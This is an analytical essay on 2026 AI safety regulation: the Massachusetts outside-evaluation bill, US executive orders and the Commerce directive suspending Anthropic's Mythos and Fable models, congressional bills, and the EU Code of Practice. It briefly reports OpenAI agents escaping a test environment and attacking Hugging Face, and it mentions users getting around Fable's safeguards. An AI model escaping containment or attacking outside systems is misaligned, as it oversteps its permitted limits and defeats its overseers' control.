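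The proposal prescribes a schedule and a list of topics but doesn't specify tests or a pass mark. According to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), the state couldn't use a bad report to halt AI development. The proposal most resembles a disclosure rule, except that an outsider writes the most important disclosure.

OpenAI objected to the frequency and depth of the Massachusetts evaluations. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, compared an Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers, and said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The company also said the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators were worried about.

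Evaluators' fees are unlikely to be the main problem. At the highest price in The Future Society's 2023 estimate, three evaluations a year would cost about €1.2 million per model. Even if high demand raised prices tenfold, the cost would be small for a company with billions in revenue.

Staff time is a more serious concern. If each evaluation took six weeks, a developer would be under evaluation for about a third of the year, and the people answering the evaluators' questions would often be the same people preparing the next launch. The amendment doesn't require an evaluation before each release, but the demands on these staff could still delay one.

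The schedule is also slightly awkward. A company could publish two risk reports a year but would need three evaluations, so evaluators would review at least one report twice. A model released the day after an evaluation could go nearly four months without another. Brundage and colleagues recommend a new review after each major release or serious incident, which would follow the risk more closely. But OpenAI might like that even less, because evaluators would arrive at its busiest times.

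OpenAI also objected that the bill would make state laws inconsistent. "Inconsistency", Fowler said, "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the bill on August 18 and 19 and asked them to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). But a developer could do the evaluations and still obey Illinois's law, though it would take more work. OpenAI had accepted Illinois's audits even though California and New York had none, so the bill's extra strictness probably bothered it more than the inconsistency.

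Critics could make a stronger case about the evaluators. The evaluations could become mandatory as early as January 1, 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to publish standards for evaluators' qualifications. Companies might have to hire evaluators before those standards were published. Kovacevich's complaint about untested auditors would apply better here than in Illinois, because these evaluators would judge how dangerous a model is, not just compare a company's conduct with its promises.

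It may also be hard to keep the evaluators independent. The amendment forbids them from depending financially on the developer, bans payments tied to the results, and requires them to declare their funding and any other recent work for the company. But there are so few frontier developers that an evaluator with two of them as clients could easily get half its income from each. More frequent evaluations would make each client more valuable. The attorney general could help by arranging pooled funding, but state money for this would depend on the legislature.

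Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The main argument for it is that evaluations might show that a company's framework is weak, while an Illinois audit checks only whether the company follows its framework. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that safety groups also support the bill, and that Google and OpenAI oppose it. It notes that the dispute came amid growing concern about rogue AI agents, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

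The outcome is still open. The House refused to accept the Senate's version on July 30, and each chamber then appointed three negotiators, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026). The Senate's negotiators include Barry Finegold, one of the people OpenAI wrote to in August. The bill was still unfinished in mid-November, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). Two weeks later, Boston 25 News' *Mass. senator says Beacon Hill ‘paralysis’ is delaying energy affordability bill* (2026) reported that negotiators had yet to settle 13 bills. Any bill without a deal by January 5, 2027, will expire.

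If this evaluation requirement fails, OpenAI and Google won't necessarily be the reason. The bill also covers housing and other economic policy, and its negotiators could easily fail to agree for reasons unrelated to AI. They could also pass it without the evaluations, which weren't in Governor Maura Healey's original proposal.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI took different sides

OpenAI's existing practice explains its position fairly well. The company supported yearly checks of a framework it was already writing, then opposed evaluations that would have required much more. We would expect this if companies mainly resist added burdens, including expense, staff time, exposure and possible delays.

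It can't explain Anthropic's position. The evaluations would apply to Anthropic too, and the company had supported Illinois's milder law, so it could have joined OpenAI in asking Massachusetts to copy that law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all very large developers that keep their best models on their own servers, so size and business model don't explain the split either.

Anthropic may expect to benefit commercially. It sells itself partly on safety, so a published evaluation that rated its models safer than its rivals' could attract cautious business customers. If it is already better prepared for outside scrutiny, the law would also cost its rivals more. But the evaluations could easily embarrass Anthropic. Evaluators would have to report on models' ability to automate AI research, and using its models to build better ones is central to Anthropic's plans.

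Anthropic's views also seem to have changed as models improved. In 2024 it objected to state enforcement of safety standards before any harm had happened, partly because nobody knew which practices worked. By 2026, Fernandez told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing and let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). Its proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, but still only at companies with large AI revenues or research budgets.

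This major reversal makes it plausible that the companies sincerely disagree. Anthropic now appears to think that letting developers judge themselves is riskier than relying on outsiders who may judge wrongly. OpenAI could just as sincerely think that the evaluations would take skilled people away from building defenses against cyberattacks. But Anthropic's support is still only a public position, which requires little of the company while the bill is stuck in negotiations.

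The two companies also disagreed over Illinois's SB 3444, which would have limited the liability of developers that published a safety framework. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Both companies already published frameworks, so the bill offered them legal protection in return for something they were already doing. OpenAI's support is easy to explain as self-interest.

Anthropic's opposition is harder to explain this way, because the bill would have protected Anthropic too. But it fits the company's 2024 proposal for SB 1047, which would have let developers control their safety plans but held them liable after a catastrophe. SB 3444 would have let developers keep that control with less liability. Anthropic might have thought this would make every developer less careful. It might also have expected to be more careful than its rivals, in which case limits on liability would help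 them more than Anthropic.

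## Why did some companies fight even a voluntary federal review before release?

In May 2026, the White House drafted an executive order inviting AI developers to let federal agencies test their most capable models before release. The draft set no pass mark, ruled out a licensing requirement, and let developers decline. President Trump still refused to sign it on May 21, hours before the planned ceremony, and press reports attributed his refusal to lobbying by some of the best-known people in the industry.

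The draft's opponents seem to have feared delay and doubted that a voluntary review would stay voluntary. Within a month, the government had given them good reason for that doubt. Resistance to prescriptive rules hardly explains their opposition, because the draft prescribed almost nothing.

### The order Trump wouldn't sign

The draft was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company had offered it only to selected partners. Under the draft, developers could have given national security agencies access to such models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favored the plan, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Semafor also reported OpenAI's support, citing an unnamed source.

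Accounts of the opposition contradict each other. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, changed Trump's mind with last-minute calls. According to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026), Musk called the report false and wrote, "I still don't know what was in that executive order", and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the decision.

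If both denials are true, the only named person who lobbied Trump beforehand was Sacks, an investor who doesn't run a frontier developer. In that case, the shelving of the order is weak evidence about how developers behave.

Sacks had earlier indicated that he could accept the draft, but he then argued that the review would work as a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory. His argument was plausible. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had also compared the plan to the government's approval of new drugs. Sacks also said that approvals before release solved "a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and other companies were already keeping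 models like Mythos from the public.

Some companies, which the reports don't name, asked only that the government have 14 days for its review instead of 90, as The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* also reports. This request is better evidence of why companies resisted than the disputed phone calls are. It shows that these companies accepted some government testing, since a company that objected to testing as such would have asked to remove it.

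The request also suggests that the companies didn't expect to be free to refuse the review. The 90 days was a maximum, so a developer that could leave after two weeks, or never take part, would have had little reason to bargain over the limit.

### Why 90 days became 30

Trump signed a new version in private on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) asks the National Security Agency (NSA) to use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who get them early.

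The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found only two notable changes between the May draft and the signed order: a shorter access period and a formal role for the Secretary of Commerce in the consultations. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) points out that both versions ruled out mandatory licensing, so a new promise to keep the system voluntary can't explain why Trump signed the second one.

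The shorter period is a better explanation. The companies had wanted the review cut from 90 days to 14, and the White House cut it to 30. This reduces the delay but doesn't address Sacks's worry that a voluntary review would become compulsory, which applies as much to a 30-day review as to a 90-day one. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

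Politics probably explains why the order came back so quickly. Trump's supporters were divided, and the week he shelved the draft, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, published a letter urging him to have the government test and approve powerful models. Agencies had been fighting too. Kahn relays a report that the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested models, didn't want to lose that role to the intelligence agencies. Adding the Commerce Secretary looks like a small concession to the department. The shorter period may have been a concession to industry that let Trump sign an order he had always been willing to sign, though no public record confirms this.

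A developer could still wait longer than 30 days to launch, because the period runs before a model goes to other trusted partners, not before it goes to the public. If the government has a model for 30 days and the partners then have it for another 30, the public launch comes on day 60.

Declining to take part could also hurt a company. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a law firm's guide for clients, suggests that companies that join may help shape the partner networks and build credibility with security agencies. If one developer gains these advantages, its rivals have a reason to join even if they dislike the review.

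Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect people. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, said the order was voluntary in name only and expected officials to use it to extend their control.

### How the government stopped two models without a licensing law

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two models that were already in use. Its letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. The two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards and was open to the public. Anthropic couldn't screen out foreigners at short notice, so it shut off both for everyone.

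Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, but it said the method had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Its broader objection, which doesn't depend on how serious this case was, is that no developer can yet make a model that resists every such trick, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

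The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and had concluded in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. The law firm thought the concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but found no precedent for a license requirement covering every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

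On June 26, Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions, and four days later it ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The public had no access to Fable for 18 days.

OpenAI changed a launch without being ordered to. According to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), also from June 26, the company was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request and had shared the partners' identities with officials. In a blog post reported by Fortune (2026) and other outlets, OpenAI said this shouldn't become the "long-term default". Chief executive Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but objected to "the government picking the customers", as quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

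A White House official later denied that the government approves or rejects releases, and said companies still decide when and how widely to launch. The Greek article *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Reporter.gr) relays this from CNBC. The denial may be true of OpenAI, which agreed to a request, but it agreed two weeks after the government had shut down its main rival's best models, so it had reason to take the request seriously.

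The administration's written framework might have settled the matter. It was finished by the August 1 deadline, but the administration wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It was still unpublished on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators demanded answers about the standards for judging a model's risk, which Warner's office called opaque in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

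Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark classified. A published test of hacking ability could give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models to score low on it. Those risks don't justify hiding the review procedure, including how long a review lasts, who decides and how a company can challenge the decision.

### Why a company might prefer a written rule

Companies usually compare a proposed rule with having no rule. After June 2026, it was more realistic to compare it with what officials would do without one, and a fairly strict statute can look good by comparison.

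With a written procedure, a developer can run a 30-day review alongside its own testing, but it can't plan for an order that arrives after launch, when customers have already built products on the model. If the law states what evidence officials need, the company also knows what to prepare and has grounds for an appeal.

Written criteria also make it harder for the government to treat rivals differently. In May, Kahn reported that the White House had blocked Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies, while OpenAI faced less scrutiny as it widened access to GPT-5.5, a model almost as capable. There may have been a technical reason for the difference, but outsiders couldn't check. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had labeled it a supply chain risk. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware that the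 government could use a role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

By the same reasoning, a company with good political connections has less reason to want a written rule, at least while its friends are in office. Even a written rule can leave officials plenty of discretion. A law that lets them block any "unsafe" model without defining "unsafe" would give Anthropic little more certainty than it had in June.

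Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had taken that position before the directive, so the directive can't have caused it. But the directive probably did affect what kind of process Anthropic wanted, as the company's draft bill later that year suggests.

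### The voluntary accord that six companies signed

On September 29, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary arrangement with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge. But the companies didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

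Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta both signed the White House's AI accord, four months after reports that the two men had helped stop a voluntary review. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

The accord and the May draft were both voluntary, and neither prescribed a particular test. The accord probably involves more ongoing work, since it calls for auditors and new board duties. But it gives the government no early access to models, no period to hold them and no say over who gets them first. This fits the prediction that companies mainly resist official power over releases.

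The comparison is imperfect, though, because Musk and Meta deny fighting the May draft and public concern had grown by September. A company that refused to sign when its rivals did would also have stood out. The signers accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", although a promise to consider a law someday commits them to little.

### Mandatory access and a duty of care

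The proposals in Congress went further than the orders and the accord. They differ a lot in what they would let the government do to a model.

| Proposal (2026) | Early access for government | Legal force | What the government could do | Status in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order, May | Up to 90 days | Voluntary | Test the model | Shelved |
| Executive order, June | Up to 30 days | Voluntary | Test the model, help choose early users | In force |
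| Export directive, June | None | Binding | Require a license | Ended June 30 |
| Warner's bill, July | At least 21 days | Mandatory | Fine developers that don't give access | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | None | Mandatory | Fine developers that break its rules | Succeeded by FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | None | Mandatory | Suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Sponsor is reworking it |
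| Senate draft, September | Undecided | Mandatory | Block a release, subject to a court challenge | Talks stalled |
| Accord, September | None | Voluntary | Nothing | Signed by six companies |
| Anthropic's draft, October | None | Mandatory | Ask a court to block a model | Anthropic is revising it |

Warner's July bill would have made the voluntary review mandatory. Developers would have to register frontier models and give the NSA the models' weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The bill defines a frontier model by its ability to perform tasks that threaten security or public safety, including abilities that someone could add by modifying it (U.S. Senate, 2026). A small company could therefore fall under the bill if its model was dangerous enough.

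The bill's minimum fine is $100,000 for each day that a model is available in breach of the rule, which is low for the largest developers. If a model earns about $8 million a day, as in the earlier illustration of delay costs, waiting 21 days could cost more than paying the minimum fine for four years. The fine could be higher, and a large company wouldn't lightly defy the NSA. But a mandatory rule with a small penalty may constrain a developer less than a "voluntary" request from an administration that can shut off its product.

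Warner later proposed 45 days of mandatory access but couldn't get that bill through the Senate on September 29. Separate Senate talks on a broader bill were also stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Those talks involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would have created a duty of care, requiring developers to design models to try to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also have blocked some releases, and developers could have challenged those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays this account from Reuters, whose sources included two Senate aides and a lobbyist.

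A duty of care is a broad performance-based rule, much like the "reasonable care" standard that the California Chamber of Commerce attacked as too vague in SB 1047. In the Senate, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The senators published no text, so nobody can yet say whether developers would have accepted the duty more easily than government testing.

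### Federal preemption as a bargaining aim

Since well before Mythos, developers had wanted Washington to give them relief from differing state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them. But an executive order can't repeal a state's law, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out in remarks quoted in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Only Congress could provide that relief, so legislators had something to trade.

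The Great American AI Act was an attempt at such a trade. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft two days after Trump signed his order. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, disclose their risk assessments before each release, and hire licensed auditors every six months. The audit duties and the limits on states would have expired together unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

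If a developer considered only existing state laws, this would have been a poor trade. Illinois requires one audit a year from 2028, while the federal draft required two. The benefit was mostly in avoiding laws that states might pass next, such as one in Massachusetts that would require evaluations every four months.

Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ-Roll Call, noted that the draft's preemption clause had already brought Trahan significant criticism. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, kept preemption on catastrophic risk but required only a yearly audit of whether developers follow their frameworks.

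Trahan has since been revising the terms so that federal law would displace only state laws that are less strict, according to Lau and colleagues, citing a November Politico report. Her new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for companies that use AI to build better AI. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

The July bill offered developers protection from stricter state rules in exchange for federal duties. The new bill would impose federal duties and still let states add their own. If developers support the July bill but oppose the new one, that will be evidence, though imperfect, that preemption was much of what they wanted. The new bill also adds duties on AI research, which give them another reason to object.

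OpenAI has been pursuing uniform rules through the states. Semafor reported in May that the White House had given the company permission to push for state regulation, despite Trump's order against unwelcome state laws. If enough states copy the same moderate law, a developer gets much of the benefit of preemption without needing Congress to act.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill turns a framework the company published in June into legislation, and the framework would apply only to developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, these developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents.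 Outside evaluators would regularly review each company and its models, and would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger.

The bill's limits on government power are more unusual. Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as in California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

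These limits would have made the June directive very difficult to issue. Commerce stopped Fable and Mythos under export law, with a letter that cited a national security concern without giving details. Under Anthropic's bill, Commerce would have had to show a judge that a flaw in the safeguards could soon cause a catastrophe, and it would have lost if Anthropic's account of the flaw is right.

Safety advocates objected that dangerous models would also be hard to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model without going to court first. The requirement that the risk be imminent seems the most serious problem. An attacker might need many months to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon, so the model could pose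 a large risk on the day of release without posing an imminent one.

The critics also disliked the rules for evaluators, who would register with Commerce but wouldn't need a license. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would forbid payments that depend on the result, but a developer could still choose an evaluator with a reputation for leniency.

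Preemption was awkward for Anthropic too. Its draft federal bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only that summer, the company had praised Massachusetts's proposal for frequent outside evaluations, which the bill might have displaced. Anthropic has told legislators that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it will rewrite it. The company may have wanted strict state laws only until a federal one arrived, or it may have thought the clause was necessary to win Republican votes.

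The draft is good evidence of what Anthropic wants, because writing a bill forces a company to choose the details. Anthropic accepted testing, outside evaluation and public reporting, which all cost money and staff time, but it put the strictest limits on the power to stop a model. In 2024, the company had asked California mainly for control over its own safety plan. Since then it has faced a government shutdown of its best models, and its main concern appears to have shifted from what safety rules require to who can enforce them and how.

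### The case for approval before release

None of the bills with published terms would require every frontier model to get government approval before release. The letter from Bannon and other Trump supporters called for approval, and something similar has public support. In a May poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's dangers, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security. But voters give nothing up by supporting a safety measure in a poll, and they may feel differently if it delays a product they use.

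The best argument for approval is that some releases can't be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights and someone finds a week later that it can help design a virus, a suspension order comes too late, because the copies are already on other people's computers. Even a model that stays on the developer's servers can do lasting damage before anyone notices. A fine or lawsuit isn't enough if the damage is far greater than the company could pay.

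A voluntary review is also likely to miss the models that most need it, because a developer that expects a bad result can skip the review and launch before a careful competitor that submits its model. Anthropic did hold Mythos back without any law, as Sacks said, but that protects the public only if every developer with a similar model does the same, and OpenAI was already offering its nearly equivalent model through a less restricted program. If approval were mandatory, careful developers wouldn't lose customers to those that would otherwise skip review, at least among companies the law could reach.

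Opponents reply that a federal review can't reach some important competitors. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones in independent tests, and Sacks used it to argue that bureaucracy could make the United States lose its lead. This is a serious objection to long delays, but a weaker one to a short review of the few models near a dangerous threshold, and it doesn't address harm caused by American models.

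Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports a different argument from OpenAI, that restricted access keeps the best tools from people who defend computer networks. Early access for trusted partners is meant to solve this, but it helps large banks and utilities much more than a small software firm that isn't on the list.

Approval would also require officials to judge whether a model is safe, and the Fable case suggests that this is difficult. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Commerce still decided after the launch that the model was too dangerous to leave in use. Either the earlier testing missed something important or the later decision was a mistake. An approval system could make both kinds of error, and it would also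 need the power to act after release.

Requiring approval before release also wouldn't address dangers that arise earlier. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they had escaped from a test environment, so requiring a license to sell the model wouldn't have prevented the attack. Preventing that kind of accident would mean regulating how companies use models internally, which developers would probably resist even more.

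These objections are strongest against a licensing system that covers every model and every risk. A narrower system could cover only models that cross a stated threshold for biological or hacking ability, give officials a fixed number of days to review each one, and let the release go ahead if they miss the deadline. That would address most of developers' 2026 complaints about delay and unstated criteria. It wouldn't satisfy Sacks, who objected that any such system tends to grow.

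Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Bills that haven't passed by early January will expire with the current Congress. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has already asked the new Democratic majority to let the government halt models that pose catastrophic risks. Democrats will still need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Preemption may therefore return as a condition of a deal, whatever happens to Trahan's current version.

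## How did developers respond to the EU's detailed code and China's fixed tests?

Many of the American proposals never became law. The European Union and China have rules in force that are more detailed than any US state's. The EU put most of its detail into a voluntary code, while China put much of its detail into a testing standard that sets question counts and pass marks.

### Four broad duties and an optional way to meet them

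The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four more duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". These providers must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report and deal with serious incidents, and keep their models secure.

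None of the four duties comes with a named test or a pass mark, so a company could do a lot of work and still not know whether it had done enough. The Code of Practice is meant to settle that. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is about systemic risk.

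Companies don't have to sign the code, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says those that do will benefit because officials will mainly check whether they follow it. A company that doesn't sign still has every duty in the Act. It must report its own measures to the AI Office, which enforces these rules, and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures one by one. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models.

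A company that refuses to sign the code has more freedom over its methods, but also more paperwork and less certainty. For example, the code calls for outside evaluators, so a company that signs has to look for them. A company that would rather use its own red team can do so if it doesn't sign, but it has to persuade officials that its red team works as well as outside evaluators, and they might disagree.

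### What companies attacked in the drafts

The code went through three drafts before the final version. The drafts became stricter in some ways and looser in others, which helps show what companies minded.

The second draft, from December 2024, was twice as long as the first and far more prescriptive. According to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, it added performance indicators for every measure and would have made companies reassess their safety frameworks every six months instead of every year. For the most severe risks, companies would have had to put roughly as much effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as they put into drawing out its best performance in their leading non-safety research projects. If a research team spent three weeks refining prompts and tools to get the best coding results from a model, safety testers would have needed to work similarly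 hard to find out whether it could help a terrorist.

The second draft was softer on outside evaluation, however. Companies had complained that mandatory outside assessment would be too burdensome and feared "de facto preapproval" of their models. The new draft limited assessment before release to a few cases and said explicitly that this wasn't preapproval. Not every developer wanted the change. CSIS reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with safety groups that outside assessment should be mandatory.

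Microsoft left the clearest record of a large company's detailed requests. Its entry in Germany's lobbying register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), shows that it sent the German economics ministry a two-page paper on February 10, 2025. The paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, calls many of the measures "overly prescriptive" and asks for "outcome-oriented" ones instead.

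Some of Microsoft's objections fit that label. It opposed a commitment to spend a fixed percentage of engineering hours on certain safety work, because this could discourage companies from automating it. This is a good argument, since a company that built a tool to do the same tests with half the staff would have broken the commitment. Microsoft also wanted more choice over how to protect stored model weights.

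In the same paper, Microsoft also said six-monthly reports would take safety engineers away from research, and it wanted to leave out details of model design that could be trade secrets. It opposed giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access, computing budgets and engineering support, and preferred outside checks after release, such as paying people who report flaws. A performance-based rule could also impose any of these burdens. Microsoft suggested relying on existing security standards where possible. Some of those contain long lists of specific controls, so it seems to have objected less to detail when it was familiar.

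Google and Meta publicly criticized the second draft that month. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the plan a "step in the wrong direction" and objected to its provisions on copyright and outside testing, according to DIGIT. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the code "unworkable and infeasible" and said it created needless hurdles for Western open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025).

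The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) nearly reversed the trade made in the second draft by dropping the performance indicators and sharpening the reporting commitments. LexisNexis described this as a move from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, thought the safeguards had otherwise become much weaker, but said the draft made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from outside assessment.

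Prescriptive rules do not seem to have been companies' main objection, since disputes over reporting and outside assessment largely continued after the third draft removed the most prescriptive part of the EU's code. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve associations from Europe's digital sector called the draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and complained about reporting. Nine days after the draft appeared, the think tank interface (2025) wrote that mandatory outside assessment before release was still "fiercely contested".

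These reactions aren't a clean test, because the associations didn't speak only for frontier developers, and companies could still hope to win changes.

### The final text

The final code kept outside evaluation but gave companies two ways to avoid it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), qualified independent evaluators must assess a model for systemic risk unless the model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or the company has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators but failed. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards.

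The code excuses a company from the evaluation if it searches for an evaluator and fails to find one, so a shortage of evaluators wouldn't hold up releases as it would under a strict rule. This removes much of the commercial risk for developers, but it also gives the public the least protection when evaluators are hardest to find. A company might not search very hard, and officials would have to judge what counts as a reasonable search.

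The AI Act itself doesn't require outside evaluation, as CSIS points out in its comparison of frontier AI rules, so companies had some basis for arguing that the code went further than the law. But a company that objects only to the code's clause on outside evaluation can refuse to sign and try to comply with the Act another way.

The list of risks also became shorter. Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested that the third draft made assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text names four risks that need particular attention: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider wider risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights,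 and write scenarios for how each risk they identify could cause harm, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, including, in broad terms, the results of their risk assessments. They must also report serious incidents to officials within days.

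The safety chapter is therefore mostly management-based, with some prescriptive requirements. It rarely fixes a method permanently. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognize that they will often need to use at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This wording avoids making today's tests permanent requirements, which was one of Microsoft's worries. It also means that signatories might have to replace their methods as the state of the art advances.

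Industry groups thought the final code was better than the drafts but disagreed about what was still wrong. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, praised its flexibility and its protection of trade secrets in Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Bitkom (2025), a German technology association, said the code was simpler but its testing duties were still very broad and vaguely worded. A more detailed list of tests would have addressed Bitkom's complaint but given Microsoft reason to renew its earlier one.

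### Who signed and who refused

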